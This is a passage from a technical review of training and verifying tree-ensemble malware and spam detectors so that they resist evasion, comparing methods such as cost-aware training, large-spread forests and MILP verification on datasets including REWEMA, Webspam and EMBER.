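A model can gain this much without cost-aware training. C3, which was trained without cost information, has an evasion cost of 0.156 on Cost 1, 15.6 times the ordinary model's. Both C2 and C3 have higher evasion costs than all 19 cost-aware models, whichever weights the attacker uses.

C3 is a poor detector, with nearly 12% false positives, but C2 has almost the same accuracy as M13 and detects slightly more spam at 1% false positives. All four evasion costs are also higher for C2 than for M13. M13's only clear advantage is fewer false positives at the default threshold.

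The best evidence for cost-aware training is M6, the only one of the 19 cost-aware models that beats C1 on accuracy, false positives and all four evasion costs. But Chen and colleagues tried 19 cost-aware settings and only three plain radii, which gave their method more chances to produce a good model. M6 and C1 were also trained with different split searches and against different assumed attackers. A greedy model trained with a plain radius would have separated these two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

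False positives complicate the comparison with the ordinary model too, because M2 flags more than four times as many benign links. Raising M2's threshold until it flags only 1% of them would cut its detection rate to 79.5%, compared with 99.7% for the ordinary model. A higher threshold can also make evasion easier for the spam M2 still detects, so the 10.6-fold gain might shrink. M1 is a better choice for most purposes, because its evasion cost is 9.9 times that of the ordinary model and it still detects 96.1% of spam at 1% false positives.

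The robust models are also larger. They all have 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24, while the ordinary model has 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the training method, because there is no ordinary model of the larger size.

### Wider boxes and forbidden changes

Training against a stronger attacker didn't reliably make the models harder to evade. From M1 to M5, the limit for negligible-cost changes grows from 8% to 32% of a feature's range, but the evasion cost rises only from 0.099 to 0.106 and then falls to 0.034. In the second family, the cost falls each time the box widens, from 0.090 to 0.044. The third family shows no clear pattern. A wider box helps only in the fourth, where the cost rises from 0.028 to 0.051. A very wide box probably leaves the algorithm few robust splits to choose from.

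Allowing small high-cost changes in training is also safer than ruling them out. M1's training assumes that high-cost changes are impossible, and the Cost 1 attacker can't make them either. Against the Cost 2 attacker, who can make them at a weight of 3, M1's evasion cost drops from 0.099 to 0.051. Cost 2 also lowers the weight of medium-cost changes from 4 to 3, but that alone couldn't bring the evasion cost below about 0.074, so the attacker must be exploiting the high-cost features. M6's training allows these features to move by 3% of their range, and its evasion cost drops much less, from 0.104 to 0.090.

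### From average costs to certificates

The paper doesn't state how many links the solver attacked. The example commands in Chen and colleagues' published code use 100 malicious inputs per model, compared with 55,732 in the test set. If the published averages come from samples of this size, the difference between 0.104 for M6 and 0.106 for M2 could easily be due to chance.

An average can also hide weak inputs. If half the links had an evasion cost of 0.002 and the other half 0.210, the average would be 0.106, but an attacker could get half of them through with almost no effort. Certified accuracy at a fixed budget would reveal this. Since MILP computes a cost for each input, the defender only has to count the correctly classified inputs whose cost exceeds the budget. Chen and colleagues report curves of certified accuracy for their L-infinity benchmarks but not for the Twitter models.

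### Other ways to use costs

Attackers keep producing new inputs, and each one would need its own certificate. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore train classifiers to satisfy rules that hold for every possible input. Under one such rule, monotonicity, raising a chosen feature never lowers the score. If adding content to a file can only raise features, and the detector is monotone in all of those features, padding a malicious file can't help it evade detection.

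Another rule covers low-cost features, which an attacker can set to any value with trivial effort. If the classifier is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, no change to these features may flip the label. Unlike a box, this rule doesn't limit how far each feature can move, but it protects only inputs that the classifier is very confident are malicious.

The training method alternates between fitting the data and fixing violations. For example, a detector for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency should score a page as more suspicious when it runs more background threads. If a verifier finds that the detector scores a page with three threads lower than the same page with one, the next round of training has to put the two scores in the right order. The process repeats until the verifier finds no violations.

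The classifier is a sum of logical rules instead of a tree ensemble. With five properties enforced at once, it had a 5.4% lower true-positive rate and a 0.1% higher false-positive rate than an ordinary XGBoost model when detecting spam accounts on Twitter.

Kireev and colleagues object to limiting each feature separately, and instead train neural networks against attackers who have a total budget or seek a profit. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) extends this approach to trees. Its method trains a neural network against cost-limited attacks, then uses the network's numerical representation of each category as input for forests and boosted trees.

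The cost of changing a single feature can vary a lot. In the paper's card-fraud data, changing an email address costs the attacker as little as 12 cents for some providers, but is impossible for addresses that are no longer available. The method made the tree models more robust in almost all the tests, although none involved malware.

For malware, choosing features that are hard to change may help more than changing how the trees split. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tests several kinds of detector, including a monotone random forest, with eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had identified correctly. All the files evaded a nearest-neighbour classifier that used EMBER features, but only 6.5% evaded one that used manually selected features. Every model in the comparison that used the manually selected features resisted at least 93% of the files.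 Each attack had only 60 seconds per file, so an attacker with more time might do better.

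## Training ensembles that can be verified quickly

A model that resists evasion can still take hours to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found no correlation between training time and verification time, so a defender can't judge from a quick training run whether verification will be practical. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues restrict which thresholds the trees can use, so that every model that meets the restriction can be verified quickly and exactly.

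### The large-spread condition

For a single tree, exact verification only requires finding the nearest leaf with the wrong label. Ensembles are harder to verify because attacks on different trees can require incompatible changes to the input. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that vote and a feature with a value of 11, which the attacker can change by up to 2. The first tree votes for the wrong label if the value drops to 10, and the second does if it rises above 12. The third tests the feature at 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both, so the majority vote stays correct.

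An ensemble is large-spread for a budget k if

|v − v′| > 2k

for every pair of thresholds v and v′ that two different trees use on the same feature. Thresholds within one tree can be as close together as they like. In the example, 2k is 4, so 12 and 17 are far enough apart but 10 and 12 are not.

The factor of 2 ensures that, for any given file, changing a feature can affect at most one tree. If an attacker could push a feature across v in one tree or across v′ in another, the feature's original value would be within k of both thresholds. The thresholds would then be at most 2k apart, which the condition forbids. The smallest attacks on separate trees therefore change separate features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. Conversely, any attack that fools several trees splits into separate parts, one for each tree.

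Requiring a large spread also rules out the construction used to prove NP-completeness, which encodes 3-SAT with many trees that test the same feature at 0.5. A large-spread ensemble can't contain two such trees.

Whether an ensemble is large-spread depends on the attacker. Trees A and B in the MILP example test x1 at 0.45 and 0.58, so their ensemble is large-spread only for budgets below 0.065. An L0 attacker can move a feature to any value, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough, and an ensemble is large-spread only if each feature appears in just one tree.

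### Checking a forest that votes

CARVE, the verifier that Calzavara and colleagues built for large-spread forests, assumes that every tree casts one vote and that the number of trees, m, is odd. For a file that the forest classifies correctly, it works in four steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change within the budget that makes the tree vote for the wrong label.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have such a change, certify the file, because the attacker can't win the vote.
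3. Otherwise, sort the changes by size and combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest.
4. Certify the file if the combined change exceeds the budget. If it doesn't, the combined change is an evasion.

Since the changes affect separate features, their sizes are easy to combine. The verifier adds them up for L0 and L1, takes the square root of the sum of their squares for L2, and takes the largest for L-infinity.

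Here is a forest of three invented trees, with entropy and imports scaled as before:

- Tree 1 votes benign if entropy is at most 0.86, and otherwise malware.
- Tree 2 votes malware if imports are at most 0.09, and otherwise benign.
- Tree 3 votes benign if entropy is at most 0.70, and otherwise malware.

The two entropy thresholds are 0.16 apart, so the forest is large-spread for a budget of 0.06. All three trees vote malware for the file at (0.90, 0.06). Tree 1 changes its vote if entropy drops by 0.04, and tree 2 if imports rise by just over 0.03. Tree 3 changes its vote only if entropy drops by 0.20, which exceeds the budget. The attacker needs two votes, so it has to change both tree 1 and tree 2. The combined change measures 0.04 in L-infinity and about 0.05 in L2, so an attacker limited by either norm can evade the forest. In L1 it measures 0.07, which is over the budget, so the file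 is certified against an L1 attacker.

The check is unreliable if the ensemble isn't large-spread. Suppose tree 3 tested entropy at 0.85 instead of 0.70. Lowering entropy by 0.05, which is within the L1 budget, would then fool both trees 1 and 3. CARVE would still combine the two smallest changes, get 0.07 and certify the file. The program doesn't check this condition, so the defender should compare the thresholds before trusting its certificates.

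The running time is on the order of N + m log m, where N is the total number of nodes and m is the number of trees. Finding the smallest change for each tree takes one pass over the nodes, and sorting the changes takes m log m steps. A forest with 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes.

### Training by pruning and shifting

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread forests. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees broke the large-spread condition, because many trees used the same important features and often the same thresholds. Choosing a subset of trees that met the condition would therefore have left only one tree.

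Even when larger subsets exist, finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard. Calzavara and colleagues prove this by turning a graph into a forest with one tree per node, where two trees share a test exactly when no edge connects their nodes. A large-spread subset of s trees then corresponds to a clique of s nodes, and finding a clique of a given size is a standard NP-hard problem.

Their training program, LSE, uses a greedy search and changes the thresholds:

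1. Train an ordinary random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and pick one tree at random to start the new forest.
2. Find the remaining tree that clashes with the new forest on the fewest features.
3. For each clash, lower the smaller threshold and raise the larger one by the same random amount. Repeat until no clashes remain or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
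4. Keep the tree if this worked, and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2 until the new forest is large enough.

Suppose the budget is 0.03 and two trees test entropy at 0.84 and 0.86. Shifting each threshold by 0.025 moves them to 0.815 and 0.885, which are 0.07 apart and satisfy the condition. But a shift can also move a threshold too close to one in a third tree, so the program may need many rounds. The program also doesn't use the training data when it shifts thresholds, so files can end up on the wrong side of them.

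Training fails if the program runs out of trees before the new forest is large enough. To make this less likely, the defender can divide the features into groups and train a smaller forest on each. Trees from different groups can't clash because they have no features in common, but each tree can use only the features in its group. Most of the best models used all the features together, but four groups worked best for 101 trees on MNIST with the largest budget.

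There is also a limit on how many trees can use a feature. If its values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.015, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can use it. Larger forests and budgets therefore make training harder. With a budget of 0.015 on MNIST, training took 28 seconds for 75 trees and 137 seconds for 101. The slowest run, on a web-spam dataset, took about half an hour.

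### The comparison with Silva

Calzavara and colleagues tested both programs on forests that tell 2s from 6s in MNIST, with 101 trees of depth 6 and an L-infinity budget of 0.015. CARVE checked a large-spread forest, and Silva, the verifier based on abstract interpretation, checked an ordinary one. The test set has 4,200 images.

| | CARVE, large-spread forest | Silva, ordinary forest |
|---|---|---|
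| Total time | 129 s | 14,448 s |
| Peak memory | 0.03 GB | 64 GB |
| Undecided images | 0 | 190 |

Silva had a limit of one minute and 64 GB per image. Raising the time limit to three minutes reduced the number of undecided images to 166, but raising it to ten minutes didn't reduce the number further.

CARVE was 112 times as fast as Silva, but the two programs checked different models, so the comparison shows the combined gain from changing both the training method and the verifier. Running Silva on the large-spread forest would have shown how much of that gain comes from the model alone. Silva also used far more memory than VoTE on the forests that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested.

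The restriction also made the forest more robust. Both forests classified 99% of the images correctly, but CARVE certified 94% as robust for the large-spread forest, while between 62% and 72% were robust for the ordinary forest. Spreading out the thresholds stops an attacker from fooling many trees by changing one feature. However, the ordinary forest had no robust training, so the result doesn't show how large-spread forests compare with GROOT or similar methods.

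### Extending the idea to boosted trees

In a forest that votes, every tree counts equally, so the attacker always targets the trees that need the smallest changes. Boosted trees add up scores, which leaves the attacker with a choice between small changes that barely affect the score and larger ones that affect it more. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, write this choice as an optimisation problem:

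maximise Σ z_ij · G_ij subject to ‖Σ z_ij · δ_ij‖ ≤ k and Σ_j z_ij ≤ 1 for every tree i

Here z_ij is 1 if the attacker moves the file to leaf j of tree i, and 0 otherwise. The vector δ_ij is the smallest change that moves the file there, and the adversarial gain G_ij is how much that move shifts the score towards the wrong label. A malicious file is safe if its score minus the largest possible total gain is still above the decision threshold.

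Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker can use the full budget on every feature, so in a large-spread ensemble, choosing the worst leaf in one tree doesn't limit the choice in another. Adding up the worst leaves is therefore exact for these ensembles, though it gives only a crude bound for ordinary ones, and verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

For L0, L1, L2 and other finite norms, the problem remains NP-hard. Calzavara and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of positive whole numbers add up to a given target. Each number becomes a tree with its own feature. For L1, changing a tree's output uses almost exactly its number from the attacker's budget and adds that number to the score. If the budget and the decision threshold both equal the target, the attacker can evade detection exactly when some of the numbers add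 up to it. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6, evasion is possible when the target is 8, since 3 + 5 = 8, but not when it is 7.

### The knapsack check

For these norms, the verifier fills in a table of the largest possible gain for each budget. The method is like the knapsack bound for stumps, but it adds one tree at a time instead of one feature. For each new tree, it either skips the tree or picks one of its leaves and adds that leaf's gain to the best result for the remaining budget.

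Consider a malicious file with a score of 2.0, a decision threshold of 0 and an L0 attacker. The attacker can gain 0.8 from tree 1 by changing one feature or 1.7 by changing two. Tree 2 offers a gain of 1.1 for one feature, and tree 3 offers 2.1 for two. The table is:

| Budget | Tree 1 | Trees 1 and 2 | All three trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 features | 1.7 | 1.9 | **2.1** |

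With one change, the attacker can't lower the score below 0.9, so the file can't evade detection. With two, the attacker can lower it to −0.1 through tree 3. A greedy search that starts with the highest gain per feature would pick tree 2 and then tree 1, for a total gain of 1.9, and miss this evasion.

The running time for L0 is on the order of m · k · 2^D, where D is the maximum depth. It stays low because k, the number of features the attacker can change, is usually small. For L1 and L2, the verifier must convert distances into whole units, with the same trade-off between precision and table size as for stumps.

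### Training and verifying the boosted models

For boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues build the condition into training instead of repairing a finished model. They modify LightGBM so that once a tree uses a threshold, later trees can't use any threshold on the same feature that would break the condition. A binary feature has only one useful split, so only one tree can use it. Training may stop early if too few splits remain, but each new tree can still correct the earlier trees' errors.

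This worked better than shifting thresholds afterwards. When telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.015, the boosted model was 97% accurate, compared with 92% for a large-spread forest of the same size. The boosted model's certified accuracy was slightly lower, at 88% compared with 89% for the forest.

To measure verification times, Calzavara and colleagues trained an ordinary LightGBM model with the same number of trees and nodes for each large-spread one. They used Silva for L-infinity and MILP for L0 and L1 on the ordinary models, and their own program, CARVE-GBM, on the large-spread models. The table gives the total times for 500 test inputs at the largest budgets, with the ordinary model first:

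| Dataset | L-infinity | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,448 s / 4 s | 23 s / 1 s | 39 s / 4 s |
| MNIST | 3 s / 3 s | 23 s / 1 s | 46 s / 4 s |
| Webspam | 2,142 s / 4 s | 902 s / 2 s | 424 s / 5 s |

The exception is MNIST under L-infinity, where Silva took one second at the smallest budget and CARVE-GBM took 13. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation, but the result shows that some ordinary boosted models are already easy to verify.

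The biggest gain in robustness was against L0 attackers on MNIST. When attackers could change three pixels, the large-spread model had a certified accuracy of 96%, while the ordinary model's robust accuracy was at most 65%. Each pixel can affect only one tree in the large-spread model, so three pixels can affect at most three trees. But against an L1 budget of 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, robustness fell from 72% to 66%. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the smaller size of the large-spread models, which they had tuned only for accuracy.

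The method also accepts a separate limit for each feature, as long as the gaps between thresholds are more than twice that limit. Calzavara and colleagues used this and similar variants to check two Twitter spam detectors against local versions of the global rules by Chen, Liao and colleagues. All the test inputs passed, and checking 63,401 links took at most 12 seconds per rule.

Some of these rules are weak, however. The stability rule allows the raw score to change by up to 8 when an attacker changes the number of tweets. That is enough to lower a spam probability from 98% to about 2%, so a detector can satisfy the rule and still be easy to evade.

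### What the restriction costs

Large-spread forests can be less accurate than ordinary forests. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary forests with 101 trees had an accuracy of 96%, while the accuracy of large-spread forests fell from 96% to 92% as the budget grew from 0.005 to 0.015. On the malware dataset, the loss reached about ten percentage points. Calzavara and colleagues say that accuracy stayed well above the share of the larger class and often matched that of ordinary forests. The boosted version lost less accuracy, matching ordinary LightGBM under L-infinity and losing at most three percentage points under L0 and L1.

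Being more accurate than always predicting the larger class is a weak standard for a malware detector, and neither paper reports detection rates at a low false-positive rate.

The defender also has to choose the budget before training. A model that is large-spread for one budget is also large-spread for every smaller one, so the fast check works for every budget up to the chosen one. For a larger budget, the defender has to retrain or use a general verifier such as MILP. L0 is an exception, because the rule that trees can't share features is the same for every budget.

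Calzavara and colleagues argue that a long training run is acceptable because it happens only once, and the defender can then verify thousands of inputs quickly. They also expect realistic attacker budgets to be small in some applications. But their search for good forest settings covered 72 combinations for each model size and budget, so the total training time can be much longer than a single run. A defender who isn't sure what attackers can do may have to repeat the search for several budgets.

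Both methods also handle only two classes, which the reviewers of the boosted paper listed as a concern. Two classes are enough to separate malicious files from benign ones, but not to identify a malware family. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, by Devos, Cascioli and Davis, shows that naively splitting a multi-class task into binary checks can give wrong results.

Other researchers are making solvers faster instead of restricting the model. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study sensitivity, or whether changing a few chosen features can alter the output for at least one possible input. They prove that checking sensitivity is NP-hard even for trees with a single test, yet their improved MILP method handles ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, including models with more than two classes. Whether a particular file can evade detection is a different question,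 but their results show that worst-case hardness doesn't rule out verifying large ordinary ensembles.

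## Certified results on malware and web-spam features

Verifiers are usually tested on images, whose pixels all have the same scale and can change independently. Two public datasets, REWEMA (Windows programs) and Webspam (web pages), have features closer to those of a security detector.

### The two datasets

REWEMA (Retrieval of 32-bit Windows Architecture Executables Applied to Malware Analysis) describes 6,271 programs, half of them malicious, with 630 features each. It covers only 32-bit programs and is less than 1% of the size of the original EMBER dataset. *Antivirus endowed with Artificial Neural Network in order to Detect Malwares Preventively* lists it as available online in January 2019, so the collection is almost eight years old or older.

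Webspam has 350,000 pages and 254 features, and 70% of the pages belong to one class. Chen and colleagues took it from the LIBSVM collection of benchmark data for their 2019 verification paper. Calzavara and colleagues used both datasets to test large-spread forests in 2023.

For those tests, each dataset was split at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The test data therefore did not reflect how new malware and spam drift away from the training data after a detector goes into use. EMBER2024 is stricter in this respect because it tests on files from later weeks.

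### Exact evasion distances on Webspam

Chen and colleagues trained two boosted models on Webspam, each with 100 trees of depth 8. One was ordinary, and the other used robust splits with a training radius of 0.05. All features were on a 0-to-1 scale. The table gives several estimates of the average L-infinity evasion distance over 500 pages.

| | Ordinary model | Robust model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
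| LP relaxation (lower bound) | 0.0002 | 0.0024 | 12 |
| Merging (lower bound) | 0.0005 | 0.011 | 22 |
| MILP (exact) | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 20 |
| Attack using only labels (upper bound) | 0.027 | 0.048 | 1.8 |

Very small changes are enough to evade the ordinary model. A distance of 0.00076 is less than a thousandth of a feature's range, so some of these evasions may not correspond to any real page, as with the Twitter links.

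The attack alone would not have revealed this fragility, because it overstated the ordinary model's evasion distance by a factor of about 35. It overstated the robust model's distance by a factor of only about 3. As a result, robust training appeared to less than double the evasion distance, when it had actually made it 20 times as large.

Merging gave much tighter bounds, at 66% and 73% of the exact distances. It took about 0.4 seconds per page for each model, while MILP took 47 seconds for the ordinary model and 84 for the robust one. At these speeds, checking all 50,000 test pages one at a time on the ordinary model would take almost four weeks with MILP but less than six hours with merging. Using chains of compatible leaves took eight times as long as plain merging on the ordinary model and raised the bound only to 0.00051.

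Robust training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98.3%, which more than doubled the number of errors on the full test set, from about 400 to 850.

The robust model also falls well short of its training radius of 0.05. At most about 30% of the 500 pages could get a certificate at that radius, because if more had an evasion distance of at least 0.05, those pages alone would bring the average above 0.015. We can't tell from the average how many actually could.

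### What large-spread forests gain on REWEMA

The next table gives Calzavara and colleagues' results for REWEMA against an L-infinity attacker. The first number in each cell is the accuracy on unmodified files, and the second is the certified accuracy at a fixed budget. The small forests have 25 trees of depth 4, and the large ones have 101 trees of depth 6.

| Budget | Small, ordinary | Small, large-spread | Large, ordinary | Large, large-spread |
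|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88% / 85% | 88% / 87% | 98% / 88% | 89% / 89% |
| 0.010 | 88% / 83% | 88% / 87% | 98% / 86% | 89% / 88% |
| 0.015 | 88% / 83% | 88% / 85% | 98% / 78% | 88% / 88% |

The difference between the two numbers is the share of files that the model gets right until someone modifies them. For the large ordinary forest at a budget of 0.015, this is 20% of all files. For the large-spread forest, it rounds to zero. The test set has about 1,880 files, so the rounding could still hide up to 18 evadable files.

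The baseline on REWEMA is 50%, the certified accuracy of a model that labels every program malicious. The baseline on Webspam is 70%, so the same certified accuracy is less impressive there.

Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on the budget. Compared with the large ordinary forest, the large-spread forest loses nine percentage points of accuracy and gains one point of certified accuracy at a budget of 0.005. It loses nine and gains two at 0.010, and loses ten and gains ten at 0.015.

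Suppose some of the files come from attackers who find every evasion within the budget, and the rest are unmodified. If attacked files are otherwise typical of the test set, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) · accuracy + q · certified accuracy

where q is the share of files under attack. At a budget of 0.015, the ordinary forest scores 0.98 − 0.20q and the large-spread forest 0.88, so the large-spread forest is better only if more than half the files are under attack. At 0.010 the break-even point is about 82%, and at 0.005 it is about 90%. These figures are sensitive to rounding, but they suggest that the restriction pays off only against attackers who are both common and fairly strong.

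The small ordinary forest and the large-spread forest with 101 trees are both 88% accurate, but at a budget of 0.015 the small forest's certified accuracy is 83%, five points lower than the large-spread forest's. The large ordinary forest is ten points more accurate than the small one, but its certified accuracy at this budget is five points lower, so a defender who chose between them on accuracy alone would pick the one that is easier to evade.

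Malware forests of this size can be verified without large-spread training, which restricts a forest's thresholds mainly to make verification fast. With a limit of one second per file, Silva left too few files undecided on the ordinary forests to affect the rounded results. Training with the restriction was still fast, and the hardest REWEMA model took 13 seconds.

### Why the choice of norm hardly matters on REWEMA

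At every budget, the large-spread forest with 101 trees has the same certified accuracy on REWEMA against L1, L2 and L-infinity attackers, to the nearest percentage point. The small forest's certified accuracy differs between attackers only at a budget of 0.015, where it is 85% for L-infinity and 87% for L1 and L2. The gap is wider on MNIST, where the small forest's certified accuracy at the same budget ranges from 83% for L-infinity to 93% for L1.

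The L-infinity attacker has an advantage over the other two only when evasion requires changing several features at once. If it can push hardly any of the features that matter across a threshold, being able to change all of them together helps little.

Calzavara and colleagues measured each feature's permutation importance, the drop in a model's performance when that feature's values are shuffled between files. The ordinary REWEMA forests relied heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests relied more on categorical and ordinal features, whose possible values are far apart.

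An ordinal feature with eight equally spaced values between 0 and 1 has neighbouring values about 0.14 apart. A threshold halfway between two of them is 0.07 from each, so a perturbation within a budget of 0.015 cannot cross it. Halfway thresholds are also out of reach for any feature with up to 34 equally spaced values. The large-spread forests' shift to such features probably explains both their robustness and their loss of accuracy, since they make less use of the numerical features that were informative in the ordinary forests.

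These features also limit the certificates, which don't cover an edit that switches a category. As with binary features, a single edit may be enough to do that. An L0 test would cover such an edit, but the REWEMA experiments don't include one, so the 88% certified accuracy could fall sharply against an attacker who changes one or two features.

### Forests and boosted trees on Webspam

The Webspam budgets are much smaller than those for REWEMA. Calzavara and colleagues chose them to match earlier work and to reduce robustness by about as much as on their other datasets, since models trained on Webspam are too fragile for larger budgets. Because the budgets were chosen to suit the models, they may not reflect how much spammers can change.

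The following table has the same format as the REWEMA table. Its last column comes from the 2025 paper on boosted trees, in which Calzavara and colleagues trained large-spread boosted models with 101 trees of up to 64 leaves each to compare them with the forests.

| Budget | Ordinary forest, 101 trees | Large-spread forest, 25 trees | Large-spread forest, 101 trees | Large-spread boosted, 101 trees |
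|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 94% / 88% | 90% / 87% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 97% |
| 0.0004 | 94% / 85% | 89% / 86% | 89% / 86% | 98% / 97% |
| 0.0006 | 94% / 81% | 89% / 85% | 85% / 82% | 97% / 96% |

At the largest budget, the large-spread forest with 101 trees is nine points less accurate than the ordinary forest and only one point more robust. The large-spread forest with 25 trees is both more accurate and more robust than the one with 101. With more trees, the training program has to move more thresholds to keep them apart, and on this dataset the damage from those changes outweighs the benefit of the extra trees.

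The distribution of the features makes this worse. Many Webspam features that are important in the ordinary forests have most of their values near zero, so useful thresholds lie close together. Tiny changes in a feature can then cross them, and moving the thresholds apart to prevent this discards information. The close spacing may also be why the ordinary boosted model had such a small exact evasion distance.

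Boosting removes most of the loss. At a budget of 0.0006, the boosted model is 12 points more accurate than the large-spread forest of the same size, and its certified accuracy is 14 points higher. Boosting might also recover the accuracy lost on REWEMA, but the 2025 paper doesn't test large-spread boosted trees on that dataset or any other malware data.

In a separate L-infinity experiment, Calzavara and colleagues tuned ordinary and large-spread boosted models for accuracy, and both reached 99%. At a budget of 0.0008, the large-spread model had a certified accuracy of 96%. Silva could only place the ordinary model's robust accuracy between 61% and 97% because it timed out on many pages. The ordinary model might be just as robust, but a defender could guarantee only 61% robust accuracy.

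The same experiment covers L0 and L1 attackers:

| Attacker | Budget | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 feature | 96% | 91% |
| L0 | 2 features | 96% | 86% |
| L0 | 3 features | 96% | 79% |
| L1 | 0.002 | 97% | 95% |
| L1 | 0.003 | 96% | 93% |
| L1 | 0.004 | 96% | 89% |

The L0 results are the easiest to relate to a real attacker, because they don't depend on how the features are scaled. When the attacker can change up to three features, certified accuracy is only nine percentage points above that of a model that always predicts the larger class. An edit to a page's text could easily affect more than three features.

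There are no comparable figures for the ordinary boosted model. MILP, which was limited to ten seconds per page, timed out on more than 90% of the pages under L0. The timeouts aren't surprising, since the exact L-infinity runs by Chen and colleagues averaged 47 seconds for a model with 100 trees.

None of these large-spread models was trained for robustness. The robust model that Chen and colleagues trained has an average evasion distance of 0.015, almost 19 times the largest L-infinity budget in the 2025 paper. It would be useful to know its certified accuracy at that budget, and whether a model could combine robust splits with a large spread. Calzavara and colleagues suggest this combination but don't test it.

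### Rules for spam on Twitter

The two Twitter spam detectors in the 2025 paper, one for accounts and one for links, passed all three rules on every test input, but the stability rule gives little protection.

The most useful rule limits how far the score can fall when an attacker changes one low-cost feature by any amount. The limit is ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9, which is the raw score that corresponds to a spam probability of 98%. If the detector gives a link a spam probability of at least 98%, the link still counts as spam after such a change, because its raw score can't fall below zero. This certificate doesn't cover changes to several low-cost features at once, and the share of spam that reaches 98% isn't reported.

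Another rule limits how much the raw score may change when every feature can move by up to a small multiple of its standard deviation. For links, the multiple is 1.5 and the score may change by up to 15, so a link's spam probability could fall from above 99.9% to below 0.1% without breaking the rule. For accounts, the multiple is 0.1 and the score may change by up to 5, enough to lower the probability from 92% to 8%.

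Satisfying the rules reduced accuracy only slightly. The large-spread models were 93% to 95% accurate on accounts and 97% to 99% on links, at most two points below ordinary boosted trees. On links, however, the best large-spread model was initially poor at recognising spam, so Calzavara and colleagues increased the weight of spam examples during training. Such a change can catch more spam but also cause more false alarms, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many more.

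### False positives and the two classes

Very different detectors can have 88% accuracy on REWEMA. If the error rate is the same for both classes, the model flags 12% of benign programs and misses 12% of malware. Under the same assumption, the large ordinary forest, at 98% accuracy, would flag about 2% of benign programs, which is still far too many.

REWEMA is also too small to test the false-positive rates that antivirus software needs. Its test set has about 940 benign programs, so one false alarm gives a rate above 0.1%. Even a detector with no false alarms on these files could have an actual false-positive rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Webspam is large enough to measure much lower rates, but neither paper by Calzavara and colleagues reports them for it.

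Reducing false positives usually means raising the decision threshold, which makes evasion easier. Suppose 80 of a forest's 101 trees vote that a file is malicious. With a simple majority, the attacker has to change 30 votes. If the detector requires 70 malicious votes to flag a file, changing 11 is enough. The fast check for large-spread forests would still work if it combined the 11 smallest changes instead of the 30 smallest. Certified accuracy could then be much lower for malicious files and higher for benign ones.

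That difference matters because only malware authors have a reason to evade detection. But in the REWEMA results, a benign file also counts as a failure if a small change would get it flagged. At a budget of 0.015, the ordinary forest has a certified accuracy of 78%. If all the benign files are robust, they account for 50 of those points, and the remaining 28 mean that 56% of the malicious files are robust. If all the malware is robust, that share is 100%. The same calculation gives a range of 76% to 100% for the large-spread forest, so the published totals don't show which forest detects more malware under attack.

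Verifiers check one file at a time, so reporting results for each class separately takes no extra computation. A defender could choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate on unmodified benign files, then report the share of malicious files that the detector catches and the verifier certifies at that threshold.

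## What it would take to verify an EMBER-sized detector

The forests that Calzavara and colleagues certified on REWEMA have up to 101 trees and 630 features. The EMBER2024 model has 500 boosted trees and 2,568 features. Existing solvers may handle a model of that size, at least for some files. The features are a bigger problem, because one edit to a program can change hundreds of them.

### Counting the variables

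A model's training settings give an upper limit on the number of MILP variables. The table compares two EMBER models with two that Kantchelian and colleagues trained on handwritten digits.

| Model | Trees | Leaves per tree | Test variables | Leaf variables | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 2017 files | 100 | 31 | 3,000 | 3,100 | No published attempt |
| Digits, ordinary | 1,000 | up to 16 | 15,000 | 16,000 | Solved |
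| EMBER2024 | 500 | up to 64 | 31,500 | 32,000 | No published attempt |
| Digits, hardened | 1,000 | up to 64 | 63,000 | 64,000 | Unfinished after a day |

The original EMBER baseline, which uses LightGBM's default size, is about a fifth as large as a model the solver could handle in 2016. The EMBER2024 model falls between the solved and unsolved digit models in size. These counts are only a rough guide to solving time. The hardened model may have been difficult partly because of its training, since MILP also took longer on the robust models Chen and colleagues tested.

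Elastic's instructions for reproducing the 2018 model don't give its number of trees or leaves, and it may not be as small as the 2017 baseline. The model file comes with the dataset, so anyone can count the trees and leaves. The same is true of the 14 models in *EMBER2024 Classifiers*.

The number of test variables is probably well below the maximum, because LightGBM sorts each feature's values into bins before training and places thresholds only between bins. The default limit is 255 bins, which *CRAFT-GBM* (2026) also uses in its experiments. All the trees share the same bins, so a feature can have at most 254 distinct thresholds, however often the model tests it.

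Across 2,568 features, this would allow about 652,000 thresholds, far more than the model's 31,500 tests, so the limit matters only for features the model uses heavily. Suppose half of the tests fall on 20 features. Those features need at most 20 × 254 = 5,080 variables instead of 15,750, which reduces the total to at most 20,830. The number of leaf variables stays the same.

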